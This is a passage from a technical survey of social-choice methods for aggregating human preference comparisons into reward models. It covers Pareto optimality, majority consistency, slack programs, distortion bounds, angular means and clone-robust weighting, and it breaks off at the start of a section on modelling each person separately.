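Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting can change the outcome. Many developers already do this with their training labels. The loss then has one term per pair, which is ℓ(r(b) − r(a)) if a majority prefers a to b, whether the vote was 3 to 2 or 5 to 0.

Ge and colleagues proved that this method guarantees PMC for the logistic loss and almost any other nondecreasing loss. If the majority ranking is feasible, the majority verdicts are separable, so large enough weights bring the total loss arbitrarily close to zero. Any θ that produces a different ranking gets at least one majority pair wrong, which adds at least ln 2 to the logistic loss. In the four-candidate example of the last section, the majority ranking is feasible, so this method returns it and ranks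 c′ above c.

But fitting to majority verdicts does not guarantee PO. Ge and colleagues proved that no linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can satisfy it. Their proof uses nine candidates and four features, but the same argument works with five candidates and three features. Suppose the candidates are replies, and the features count each reply's examples, sources and definitions. The replies are Plain (0, 0, 0), Examples (4, 0, 0), Sources (0, 4, 0), Definitions (0, 0, 4) and Mixed (1, 1, 1). Mixed is the average of the other four, so no linear reward can rank it first.

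Suppose majorities prefer Mixed to every other reply, Plain to Examples and Sources, Examples to Sources and Definitions, Sources to Definitions, and Definitions to Plain. Any feasible ranking puts at least one reply above Mixed. For each reply that could be, the table gives a profile of five linear voters who produce exactly these majorities and who all prefer Mixed to that reply. (Initials stand for the replies.)

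| Reply ranked above Mixed | Profile in which everyone prefers Mixed to it |
|---|---|
| Plain | One voter each: E M P S D; S M P E D; S M E D P. Two voters: D M P E S |
| Examples | Two voters each: P M E S D; S M E D P. One voter: D M P E S |
| Sources | Two voters each: P M E S D; E M S D P. One voter: D M P E S |
| Definitions | Two voters each: P M E S D; E M D P S. One voter: S M D P E |

Every voter ranks Mixed second, so everyone prefers Mixed to any reply that nobody ranks first. All four profiles have the same majorities, so the rule returns the same ranking for each and violates PO on at least one of them. The Copeland rule also uses only majority directions, but in a classical election it satisfies PO because it can put Mixed first.

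### Filling the ranking one position at a time

To satisfy both axioms, a rule therefore has to know which majorities are unanimous. Ge and colleagues proposed one called *leximax Copeland subject to PO*, or LCPO:

1. Compute every candidate's Copeland score and list the unanimous pairs.
2. For the first position, try the candidates in order of Copeland score. Accept the first one that some linear reward can rank first while ordering every unanimous pair correctly.
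3. Keep that choice fixed and fill the second position in the same way, then the third, until the ranking is complete.

Each test in step 2 uses the linear program described earlier, which requires the preferred candidate in each pair to lead by at least 1. The pairs are the unanimous ones and those determined by the positions filled so far, including the position being tested.

For example, in the first profile in the table, Mixed has a Copeland score of 4, Plain and Examples have 2 each, and Sources and Definitions have 1 each. The only unanimous preference is for Mixed over Plain. Suppose the rule breaks ties in the order Plain, Examples, Sources, Definitions.

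| Position | Reply tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mixed | Rejected |
| 1 | Plain | Rejected |
| 1 | Examples | Accepted |
| 2 | Mixed | Accepted |
| 3 | Plain | Accepted |
| 4 | Sources | Accepted |
| 5 | Definitions | Accepted |

Mixed fails the first test because its four difference vectors from the other replies sum to zero, so adding the four inequalities would give 0 ≥ 4. Plain fails because it would have to rank both above and below Mixed. Without the PO constraint, Plain would have come first, against the wishes of all five voters. The weights (4, −1, −2) produce the final ranking, with rewards of 16 for Examples, 1 for Mixed, 0 for Plain, −4 for Sources and −8 for Definitions.

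LCPO has four guarantees:

- **PO** holds because every test includes the unanimous pairs.
- **PMC** holds because, when a feasible majority ranking exists, it is also the Copeland ranking and passes every test.
- **Majority consistency** means that a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first also comes first in the output. Such a candidate has the highest Copeland score, and it passes the test because at least one voter's own ranking puts it first.
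- **Winner monotonicity** means that the winner stays first if a voter moves it up. The move can't raise a rival's Copeland score, and any new unanimous pair it creates favors the winner.

These guarantees cover only the listed candidates. Many weight vectors produce the same ranking of those candidates but can rank new replies differently, and LCPO gives no reason to prefer one vector over another. A new reply with one example, five sources and one definition gets a reward of −3 under the weights (4, −1, −2), which places it below Plain, but a reward of 1 under (8, −1, −2), which places it above Plain.

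Even when all voters agree about a new reply, the learned ranking can contradict them. Suppose the five voters' weights are (8, −1, −2), (−1, 4, −2), (2, 10, 1) and, for the last two, (−1, −2, 40). These weights produce the rankings in the first profile, and all five voters prefer the new reply to Plain. A learner who settles on (4, −1, −2) ranks it below Plain. The learner couldn't have detected the problem from the rankings, because they are also consistent with the first voter having weights (4, −1, −2). *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* argues that PO should also apply to comparisons outside the data, which is a stronger requirement than LCPO meets.

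### What the rule needs to know

LCPO requires some linear reward that respects all the unanimous pairs. If the voters' rewards are linear, each of them meets this requirement. If they aren't, there may be no such reward. For instance, if the only feature is the number of examples and every voter prefers one example to none or two, no linear reward can agree with them, so every candidate fails the first test and LCPO returns nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues object that a developer can't check whether voters are linear without collecting complete rankings.

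Computing the rule requires knowing only which candidate the majority prefers in each pair and which pairs are unanimous, not every voter's complete ranking. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from a sample, or predicting each voter's full ranking from a few answers. Majorities are easy to estimate unless they are narrow, but unanimity is harder. If 1% of a large population disagrees about a pair, a random sample of 100 people will still be unanimous 37% of the time. Each pair wrongly counted as unanimous adds a constraint that shouldn't be there, and several such constraints can contradict one another.

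The number of tests also grows quickly. With m candidates there are at most m(m + 1)/2 tests, which is 15 for the five replies and about two million for 2,000 replies.

### Why linear Kemeny overrules everyone

The classical Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements, where a disagreement is one voter ordering one pair differently from the ranking. The linear version picks the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements. The linear version's loss isn't convex, so the theorem about ordinary fitting doesn't apply to it. It satisfies PMC, and Ge and colleagues proved that it also satisfies a form of separability that LCPO fails. This property means that if the rule produces the same ranking for two groups of voters, it also produces that ranking for the groups combined.

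But linear Kemeny violates PO. The counterexample has seven features and 20 candidates, placed so that seven conditions on the weights determine how the disputed pairs are ranked: θ₁ > θ₂, θ₂ > θ₃, and so on up to θ₆ > θ₇, then θ₇ > θ₁. These conditions form a cycle, so at least one must fail. All six voters satisfy the first condition, and each voter fails a different one of the other six.

The first condition determines the order of one pair of candidates, while each of the others determines the order of three pairs. Breaking the first creates 6 disagreements, one per voter, and satisfying the other six conditions creates 18 more, for a total of 24. Breaking one of the others gives a total of 30, because five voters then disagree with the ranking on three pairs each. Linear Kemeny therefore breaks the first condition, which reverses the only one of these pairs on which all voters agree.

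Requiring linear Kemeny to follow the voters whenever they all rank a pair the same way restores Pareto optimality (PO) but loses separability. Two groups can each have a pair that all their members rank the same way, but on which the combined group disagrees, so the constraint no longer applies to that pair.

### Adding a slack to each candidate

Nasipuri and colleagues take a different approach, which always returns an answer. They let each listed candidate c depart from the linear reward by its own *slack* ε_c:

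r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c

Their program chooses θ and the slacks to minimize Σ |ε_c|, the total slack, subject to

⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η

for every required pair, in which a has to beat b. The margin η is a small positive number, and each weight has to lie between −1 and 1. The required pairs are the majority preferences, including the unanimous ones. If the majorities form cycles, the method sorts the candidates by their number of majority defeats and drops the verdicts that go against this order. It never drops a unanimous pair. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and every candidate that b beats, so a has fewer defeats.

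Suppose every voter ranks the reply with one example first, the reply with two second and the reply with none last. With η = 1, the program sets the weight to 0.5 and gives the one-example reply a slack of 1.5. The rewards are then 0 for no examples, 2 for one and 1 for two, which matches the voters' ranking.

With the slacks included, the reward satisfies PO and PMC on any profile, even if the voters are not linear. It also puts a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. But nobody can compute a slack for a candidate that has not been compared. If the language model writes another reply containing one example, that reply has the same features as the earlier one but gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 2. Only θ carries over to new candidates, and the linear part of the reward does not have these guarantees on its own.

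On the first five-reply profile with η = 1, the program sets the weights to (−0.25, −0.5, −0.75) and gives Mixed a slack of 2.5. Mixed ranks first with a reward of 1 when the slack is included, but without it the reward is −1.5, below Plain's reward of 0, although all five voters prefer Mixed to Plain. The program has the same constraint for a 3 to 2 majority as for a 5 to 0 one, so its linear part depends only on majority directions and, by the impossibility theorem, must violate PO on some profile.

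The linear part may order many required pairs incorrectly, so Nasipuri and colleagues add a penalty λ Σ u_ab in their second program. Here u_ab is the amount by which the linear part alone falls short of the margin on the pair, or zero if it meets the margin. Minimizing the number of incorrectly ordered pairs directly would require an integer program, which is much harder to solve.

Minimizing shortfalls can leave more reversals than necessary, since one large shortfall can outweigh several small ones. In an example from the paper, four candidates have feature values of −3, −2, −1 and 60, and a single voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. A negative weight reverses four of the six pairs and a positive weight reverses two, yet the first program yields a negative weight. The paper reports that a penalty with λ = 30 makes the weight positive, but the formula doesn't support this, since the objective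 is about 156 at the best negative weight and 212 at the positive weight the paper gives.

The total slack is limited. Without the penalty, it is at most η⌊m²/4⌋ for m candidates, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is because the program could always set every weight to zero and space the slacks η apart in the required order, centered on zero. With the penalty, the limit is the smaller of

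η⌊m²/4⌋ + λη|P| and (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋

where |P| is the number of required pairs and Δ is the largest distance between the feature vectors in any of them. Some profiles need at least half of η⌊m²/4⌋, because their candidates' features are so similar that the linear part can contribute little. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/m², the total slack stays below a constant however many candidates there are, but only because the required margins shrink too.

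### The test on deliberation data

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project on democratic deliberation. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic. The researchers sampled 500 elections at a time, which gave 2,000 candidates, and represented each candidate by an embedding of 768 numbers. They counted how many required pairs the linear part alone reversed.

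| Method | All required pairs reversed | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Slack program without penalty | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack program with penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The researchers counted reversals on the same pairs they used to fit each method, and they describe no held-out elections. The results therefore measure how well each method fits the data, not how well it predicts preferences between new statements.

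A close fit is also easy to achieve with this many features. By an extension of Cover's counting argument, even random rankings of 500 separate groups of four candidates would have a 50% chance of being fit perfectly with about 960 features in general position. With 768 features, a method that focuses on matching the majority's preference in each pair could get few pairs wrong without having learned much about what people like.

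Results with fewer features are consistent with this. When the researchers compressed the embeddings to 150 features, the program with the penalty reversed 23.48% of the required pairs and Bradley-Terry reversed 25.71%. Bradley-Terry reversed fewer of the unanimous pairs, 8.34% compared with 9.26%, and it also reversed fewer of them with 200, 250 and 500 features.

The comparison may also understate how well Bradley-Terry performs. Its weights had to lie between −1 and 1, like those of the slack programs, which can distort the fit because Bradley-Terry depends on the size of the weights. The researchers also limited the optimization to 100 iterations. Finally, the test counts majority verdicts, which the slack programs fit, while Bradley-Terry fits individual votes.

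### Choosing for total utility

Axioms such as PO don't measure how much people gain or lose from a decision. If each voter's reward for a candidate measures how much that voter benefits, a natural aim is to pick the candidate with the highest total reward, or *utilitarian welfare*. Rankings contain only part of the information needed to do this. *Distortion* measures how much welfare a rule can lose as a result. It is the welfare of the best candidate divided by the welfare of the chosen one, in the worst case over all rewards consistent with the rankings.

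Suppose a reply has two features, the share of its text that gives examples and the share that gives sources. One reply contains only examples, (1, 0), and the other only sources, (0, 1). Each voter's weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Two of three voters prefer the reply with examples.

If the rule picks the examples, the worst case is that the first two voters barely care, with weights close to (0.5, 0.5), while the third has weights (0, 1). The examples then have a welfare of about 1 and the sources about 2, so the distortion is 2. If the rule picks the sources, the distortion could be as high as 5. This happens when the first two voters have weights (1, 0) and the third barely cares, which gives the examples a welfare of about 2.5 and the sources about 0.5.

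A lottery can do better than either choice. If it picks the examples with probability 8/13, its expected welfare is always at least the best welfare divided by 1.44.

Without features, the distortion of even the best rules grows with the number of candidates, which makes the guarantees useless for chatbots, since they can write an enormous number of replies. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) showed that with linear utilities, distortion can depend only on the number of features, d. As in the example, the result assumes that features and weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. It also assumes that each voter's weight vector is a weighted average of the candidates' feature vectors, so that the candidates are varied enough to reflect what voters want.

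| Type of rule | Candidates' features known | Candidates' features unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | At most d³; no rule can beat order d² | Open |
| Randomized | Order √d, which is the best possible | At most order d |

The deterministic rule is called *maximum coordinate plurality*. For each of the d features, it selects the candidate with the highest value, which gives at most d finalists. Each voter then votes for their favorite finalist, and the finalist with the most votes wins.

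The d³ bound has a short proof. A voter's weights add up to 1, so at least one is 1/d or more. Since the voter's weight vector is an average of candidates' feature vectors, some candidate scores at least 1/d on that feature, and so does the finalist for it. That finalist gives the voter a utility of at least 1/d². With n voters, the winner gets at least n/d votes, so its welfare is at least n/d³, while no candidate's welfare can exceed n.

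The randomized rule, called the *linear stable lottery rule*, flips a fair coin to choose between two lotteries:

- The first draws a committee of k = √d candidates and picks one of its members at random. It draws the committee from a "stable" distribution, which means that for any candidate c, the expected number of voters who prefer c to the whole committee is at most n/k. Such a distribution exists for every profile.
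- The second picks candidates with probabilities that make their average feature vector as close as possible to equal shares of all d features, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of closeness. This guarantees every voter an expected utility of at least 1/d.

Let W₁ and W₂ be the expected welfare of the two lotteries and W* that of the best candidate. Every voter who doesn't prefer the best candidate to the whole committee likes some member at least as much. The others lose at most 1 each, and on average there are at most n/k of them. The expected total welfare of the committee's members, kW₁, is therefore at least W* − n/k. The second lottery gives W₂ ≥ n/d, so n/k is at most (d/k)W₂. With k = √d, this becomes

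W* ≤ √d (W₁ + W₂)

The rule's own expected welfare is (W₁ + W₂)/2, so its distortion is at most 2√d.

For 16 features, the bounds are 8 for the randomized rule and 4,096 for the deterministic one. For 768 features, they are about 55 and about 450 million, respectively. Bounds this large give little assurance in practice, and they don't apply directly to ordinary embeddings, which contain negative numbers.

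Distortion on real profiles can be much lower than in the worst case. For any given profile, linear programming can find the candidate or lottery with the lowest distortion. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik did this for movie ratings and for a survey of opinions on abortion. In both, distortion fell as they used more features, although the theoretical worst case rises. Even plurality, which picks the candidate with the most first-place votes, came close to the best achievable welfare.

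All these rules choose among the listed candidates, and none scores a new one. The linear programs could in principle compare a new candidate's welfare with a listed one's, since they need only the new candidate's features, but the researchers don't use them this way.

Noisy answers allow another kind of bound, because their frequencies partly reflect how much people care. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for voters with utilities between 0 and 1 whose answers each follow the Bradley-Terry model. The bounds depend on a number that measures how sharply answers respond to differences in utility. The Borda winner, which Bradley-Terry fitting with free scores ranks first, has a worst-case distortion that grows at least in proportion to this number and at most with its square. If each voter answers one question, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about half this number. Maximal lotteries,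 which choose a probability distribution over replies that no other distribution beats on average in majority votes, achieve this bound. But they cover only replies that people have compared, unless a fitted model supplies the missing votes.

### Combining the voters' weights

If the learner knew each voter's weights, it could guarantee PO for new candidates by averaging them. When every voter prefers a to b, ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ is positive for each voter's θ, so it is also positive for the average, whether or not anyone has compared a and b. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi in support of such weighted sums. Under standard assumptions about choice under risk, if society is indifferent whenever everyone in it is indifferent, its preference must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

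Averaging can still shut out a minority. Suppose 60% of voters have some weight vector θ and the other 40% have −θ. The average points in the direction of θ, so the minority disagrees with the result on every pair. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes the *angular mean*, the direction that minimizes the average squared angle to the voters' weight vectors. In the example, it lies 72° from the majority's vector and 108° from the minority's.

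If the distribution of new candidates is the same in every direction, a voter and a rule whose weight vectors are φ degrees apart order a random pair differently with probability φ/180. The majority therefore agrees with the angular mean on 60% of pairs and the minority on 40%, matching their shares of the voters. Baharav and colleagues proved that under this distribution, every group of voters with identical weights gets at least its proportional share of agreement on average. Unlike the guarantees of LCPO and the distortion rules, this one applies to candidates that nobody has judged.

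The angular mean also satisfies PO on new pairs. If it ranked some pair the opposite way from every voter, reflecting it across the plane on which the two candidates tie would bring it closer to every voter's weights, so it couldn't have been the minimum. For the three voters in the grief example, the angular mean makes a sentence about faith lower a reply's score by about one ninth as much as a suggestion raises it. The fraction is one quarter for the Bradley-Terry fit and one third for the average of the voters' private weights.

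Baharav and colleagues compared the two means on real data, using weights that earlier studies had estimated for voters on food donations, kidney allocation and the dilemmas of self-driving cars. The means were almost identical, at most 1.2° apart in all three datasets, because the voters mostly agreed. To create more conflict, the researchers kept only the two features on which voters differed most. With the ordinary average, the worst-off voter in the kidney data then got only 30% of a proportional share of agreement, while with the angular mean every voter got at least 3.3 times that share.

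## How does the choice of compared candidates affect the ranking of new ones?

Suppose half of a large group cares only about how many suggestions a reply contains, and the other half only about how many sources it cites. In some of the pairs they compare, one reply has an extra suggestion and an extra source, and everyone prefers it. In all the other pairs, one reply has two more suggestions and the other has one more source, and the group splits evenly. A linear Bradley-Terry fit then gives a source twice the weight of a suggestion, so it ranks a new reply with one source above a new reply with one suggestion. If the disputed pairs had instead compared two extra sources with one extra suggestion, the fit would reverse this ranking.

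More answers to the same questions would not change either result. The group splits evenly at any rate of exchange, but a linear reward can have only one rate, and the compared pairs determine which. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this problem does not arise if some available reward model reproduces the pooled preferences, because the best fit then matches them on every compared pair, however often each pair appears. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce the preferences, the best-fitting one changes with how often each candidate appears in the comparisons.

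### What one paraphrase can do

Near-duplicates are a common reason for a compared set to be lopsided. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's replies to one prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, so the same answer can appear many times with different wording, order or length. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which a single duplicate changes the winner. The example has no features, but adding two features shows how the duplicate affects new candidates.

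In this example, each reply has two features, detail and warmth, scored from −1 to 1 with 0 as the average. Three types of people compare replies, and their choices are noisy, following the Bradley-Terry model.

| Type | Share of people | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 30% | −2.3 | −4.6 |
| 3 | 30% | −2.3 | 2.3 |

People compare three replies, scored on detail and warmth: Detailed (1, 0), Warm (0, 1) and Neutral (0, 0). They prefer Detailed to Warm in 64% of answers, Warm to Neutral in 64%, and Neutral to Detailed in 55%. If they compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives detail a weight of 0.24 and warmth a weight of 0.12, so Detailed ranks first.

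Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of Neutral with the same features, and people again compare every pair equally often. The weights become 0.13 on detail and 0.23 on warmth, so Warm ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The order of new replies changes too. Before the paraphrase is added, the model gives (1, 0.5) a reward of 0.30 and (0.5, 1) a reward of 0.24. Afterwards, the rewards are 0.25 and 0.30, even though 56% of people would prefer the first reply.

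This happens because the fit ranks these replies by Borda count, which depends on the other replies each one is compared with. Warm does well against Neutral, while Detailed does badly against it, and the paraphrase of Neutral makes both results count twice. A paraphrase of Detailed would instead have moved Neutral above Warm.

### Weighting candidates by the space they cover

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang call a fitting method *robust to approximate clones* if a near-duplicate can have only a small effect. Formally, for every compared set and every δ > 0, there must be a distance ε > 0 such that adding a candidate within ε of an existing one has two consequences:

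- The rewards of the two near-duplicates differ by at most δ.
- No existing candidate's reward changes by more than δ.

The definition applies when the vote shares in the data equal those in the population. When they differ, extra comparisons can be useful even if they involve a duplicate. The example shows that standard Bradley-Terry fitting does not satisfy the definition. A developer can merge exact copies before fitting, but paraphrases are harder to identify.

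Their solution is to give each compared candidate a weight. They choose a reference space that represents all possible candidates, and the weight w(x) is the share of that space that lies closer to x than to any other compared candidate. The fit then minimizes

−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x beats y) ln σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

where the first sum covers all ordered pairs, p(x beats y) is the share of answers that favor x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. At the minimum, every candidate x satisfies

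Σ w(y) p(x beats y) = λ r(x) + Σ w(y) σ(r(x) − r(y))

with both sums over all compared candidates y. (A candidate counts as beating itself half the time.) The left side is x's win rate, with each rival counted according to its weight, and the fitted rewards rank the candidates by this number. Two near-duplicates have nearly the same results against everyone else, and together they have about the same weight as the original had alone. Adding the duplicate therefore hardly changes the equations. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if each person's reward changes only gradually with distance.

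In an example where the reference space is a unit square, candidates at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-duplicate of the third candidate is added at (0.9, 1), the first two candidates' weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24, and the two near-duplicates have a combined weight of 0.42.

The choice of reference space can still change which reply ranks first. In the example with Detailed, Warm and Neutral, if the developer assumes that no reply will be colder or less detailed than average, both scores run from 0 to 1. Neutral then has a weight of 0.25, and Detailed ranks first with a weighted win rate of 54%, against 48% for Warm. If the scores run from −1 to 1, Neutral has a weight of 0.56, and Warm ranks first with 55%, against 50% for Detailed. Extra copies of Neutral don't change either result. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends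 on the choice of embedding, distance measure and reference space.

One way to choose the reference space is to ask which candidates the reward model will have to score. The weighted fit uses the nearest compared candidate in place of each unseen one, and Procaccia and colleagues show that this approximates the fit that would result if people compared every candidate in the reference space. If that space is full of replies that no language model would write, the fit therefore gives weight to the wrong candidates.

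The researchers tested the weighted fit on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote replies that focused on food, art or romance, and simulated three types of annotator with different interests. A second dataset added replies about restaurants, which are near-duplicates of those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. With standard fitting, adding the restaurant replies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted fit, the averages barely changed. The experiment used small neural networks and compared each reply about once, so the method worked outside the conditions of the theorem. But the researchers designed the replies and annotators to make duplicates matter, and they draw no conclusion about how often this happens in real data.

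Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticize the weights because close neighbors can have very different ones. In the unit square, an exact copy of the original at (1, 1) would split the weight equally with it, but moving the copy slightly to the left gives it 0.395 and leaves the original only 0.025. This is harmless with plenty of answers, since both rewards come out nearly the same. If each reply has only a few answers, however, a whole cluster's influence may depend on the answers about one of its members.

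Berriaud and Wattenhofer instead require that near-duplicates have similar weights and that adding a duplicate changes only the weights of nearby items. They construct weights that meet these conditions in Euclidean space, mainly for combining the tasks in a benchmark. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) extends the idea to any measure of distance by linking items within a threshold of each other and combining the results for a range of thresholds.

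### Unanimity on pairs nobody compared

A linear fit that is robust to clones can still reverse a unanimous preference, and the robustness can even make a reversal more likely. In the earlier four-candidate example, the voters agreed only that c′ was better than c. These two candidates are near-duplicates, so the weights can make that comparison count for less.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether better-chosen comparisons could prevent such reversals, and extend Pareto optimality (PO) to candidates outside the data. A linear voter's preference between two candidates depends only on the direction of their difference vector. A fitted θ satisfies *PO over all directions* if ⟨θ, x⟩ is positive whenever x is a direction for which ⟨v, x⟩ is positive for every voter's weights v.

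If the voters agree on any direction, this condition is equivalent to requiring that the fitted weights be a sum of the voters' weight vectors, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. In the four-candidate example, two voters have weights (1, 4) and one has (−1, 0), so the second fitted weight must be at least four times the first. The actual fit, (0.337, 0.195), does not meet this requirement. Ranking c′ above c would require only a factor of two, so a model could satisfy the condition on the compared candidates and still rank a new pair opposite to how every voter ranks it.

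The main positive theorem shows that every best-fitting linear reward satisfies PO over all directions when the data are ideal, meaning that the difference vectors all have length 1 and cover every direction equally, and every voter judges all of them. At least two voters must have weights that point in different directions, because otherwise the loss may have no minimum. The loss function must also be convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero, and the logistic loss meets these requirements.

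The proof uses the symmetry of the data, which look the same from every angle, so a voter's total loss depends only on the length of θ and on its angle to the voter's weights. For a fixed length, a smaller angle means a smaller loss, because θ then matches more of the voter's comparisons. Now suppose that θ violates PO, meaning that every voter prefers some direction x but ⟨θ, x⟩ is negative. Hollender and Kraiczy rotate θ toward x, keeping its length the same, until its angle to every voter's weights is smaller. This lowers every voter's loss, so the original θ was not the best fit. Nor is θ = 0 the best fit, because a small step from zero in a direction that every voter prefers reduces every voter's loss.

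In the four-candidate example, the fitted weights are (0.337, 0.195). All three voters prefer the direction (−1, 0.5), but its inner product with these weights is negative. Rotating the weights to their mirror image across the line perpendicular to that direction gives about (−0.05, 0.39), which has the same length. The inner product with (1, 4) rises from 1.12 to 1.50, and with (−1, 0) from −0.34 to 0.05. On ideal data, all three voters would therefore have a lower loss after the rotation.

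By the same symmetry, the directions that a voter prefers average to a multiple of that voter's weights, and the winning directions under the model average to a multiple of θ. The best fit under the logistic loss makes the model's average match the voters' average, so θ points in the same direction as the average of the voters' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. Every voter therefore has equal influence, whereas in the opening example whoever chose the pairs could favor either half of the group.

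Equal influence doesn't protect minorities, because an average can still agree with the majority on every pair, but it can also contradict a majority. For the voters in the four-candidate example, the ideal fit is proportional to (−0.27, 1). It ranks c′ above c and b above a, although two of the three voters prefer a to b. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency can fail even on ideal data. If 60% of voters have weights (1, 0) and 40% have (0, 1), the axiom requires θ to point exactly along (1, 0), whereas the logistic fit points along (0.6, 0.4).

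### How much uniformity the guarantee needs

The lengths of the difference vectors can vary at random within a limit, provided that they have the same distribution in every direction and for every voter. If the lengths depend on direction, PO can fail even when the directions are uniformly distributed. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this with an example in which the lengths trace an ellipse and two groups of voters disagree about almost everything.

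In a larger version of their example, 60% of voters have weights (1, 1) and 40% have (−1, −0.93). Everyone prefers the change (−1, 1.03), which lowers the first feature by 1 and raises the second by 1.03. If the difference vectors between compared candidates are equally long in all directions, the logistic fit makes the second weight 1.16 times the first, so the change raises the fitted reward. If the vectors instead trace an ellipse twice as long along the second feature as along the first, the ratio drops to 0.91 and the change lowers the fitted reward. The ratio drops because the fit gives a feature less weight per unit when the same split of votes occurs over a longer distance.

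Length also depends on the units of the features, which are often arbitrary. Applying an invertible linear map to the features, such as a change of units, doesn't change the predictions of a Bradley-Terry fit without a penalty, and it doesn't affect unanimity either. The guarantee therefore extends to any data that such a map would make uniform, including difference vectors with a multivariate normal distribution, even if they vary much more in some directions than in others.

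Normalizing the lengths of the difference vectors can lead to a violation of Pareto optimality (PO) when the vectors vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose they are normally distributed and vary twice as much along the second feature as along the first. If 60% of voters have weights (1, 1) and 40% have (−0.93, −1), PO requires that the second fitted weight be no larger than the first. The logistic fit satisfies this, with a ratio of second weight to first of 0.87. After every difference vector is scaled to length 1, the ratio rises to 1.08, which violates PO. Rescaling the features so that the difference vectors vary equally in all directions before normalizing their lengths would be safer.

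The theorem also assumes a continuous distribution of comparisons, which amounts to infinite data. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how large a finite sample must be. If there are fewer voters than features, no finite sample is likely to achieve exact PO over all directions. For example, with three written principles as voters and 768 features, the permitted weight vectors lie in a three-dimensional subspace, and almost any sampling error moves the fitted vector outside it.

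But the resulting violations may be rare. Suppose the three principles' weight vectors are at right angles, and each of 33,000 pairs, whose directions are uniformly random, is labeled according to one principle picked at random. The usual large-sample approximation then puts the fitted weights about 16 degrees from their target. The model reverses fewer than 1% of the new pairs on which all three principles agree, and these are mostly pairs whose candidates score close together under at least one principle.

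### Changing the data in practice

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest two ways to bring real comparisons closer to the ideal. A developer can divide each difference vector by its length before computing the loss, which doesn't change any linear voter's preferences. The developer can also run a principal component analysis on the normalized vectors to see whether they are concentrated in a few directions, and then give more weight to comparisons in underrepresented directions. Reweighting can't help with a direction that no pair covers, so some datasets would need new comparisons.

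Normalizing the lengths alone fixes the four-candidate example, even though its directions are far from uniform. The best logistic fit changes from (0.337, 0.195) to about (−0.40, 2.03), which satisfies PO over all directions. As on ideal data, the drawback is that b now ranks above a, although two voters prefer a.

The closest large-scale test, in *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025), had the different purpose of helping reward models distinguish responses with small but decisive differences, such as a single bug in otherwise correct code. Such pairs have similar embeddings, so they have little influence on Bradley-Terry training even when the model ranks them incorrectly. The paper's method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance between paired embeddings and divides it by that pair's own distance. Unlike the normalization that Hollender and Kraiczy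 propose, it changes how much a pair counts in training but not the predicted difference in reward.

Xie and colleagues trained two language models as reward models on two datasets of 80,000 comparisons each. They measured how often the models chose the better reply on RewardBench, a benchmark of labeled pairs.

| Language model and training data | Average accuracy, standard | Average accuracy, NormBT | Reasoning accuracy, standard | Reasoning accuracy, NormBT |
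|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 74.6% |

The gains were largest in reasoning, where the paired replies were closest together. Some other categories got slightly worse, and the Llama model trained on Skywork lost about two points on chat. The models' embeddings change during training, so the typical distances between them change too. When the method did not track the average distance, the first model's average accuracy fell to 67.8%, below that of the standard method.

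These results show that short difference vectors can contain useful information that standard training makes little use of. They don't show whether NormBT treats voters more fairly, because the benchmark has one correct answer per pair and doesn't record who disagrees. A test of PO would need several judgments of each pair, which are easy to collect when the voters are written principles and a language model applies them.

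Choosing pairs for fairness can also conflict with choosing them for statistical efficiency. Methods that concentrate on the most informative questions need fewer answers if one reward model fits everybody. But when voters have different preferences, concentrating on some directions also changes the compromise between them, as the rate of exchange did in the opening example.

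## Should each person be modelled separately and the predictions put to a vote?

Most of the methods described so far combine everyone's preferences into one reward and then apply it to new candidates. A developer can instead fit a separate model to each person's comparisons, predict how that person would rank the new candidates, and then hold a vote on the predicted rankings. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes this approach under the name *virtual democracy*. Each predicted ballot includes every new candidate, as in a classical election.

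### How the order can change the winner

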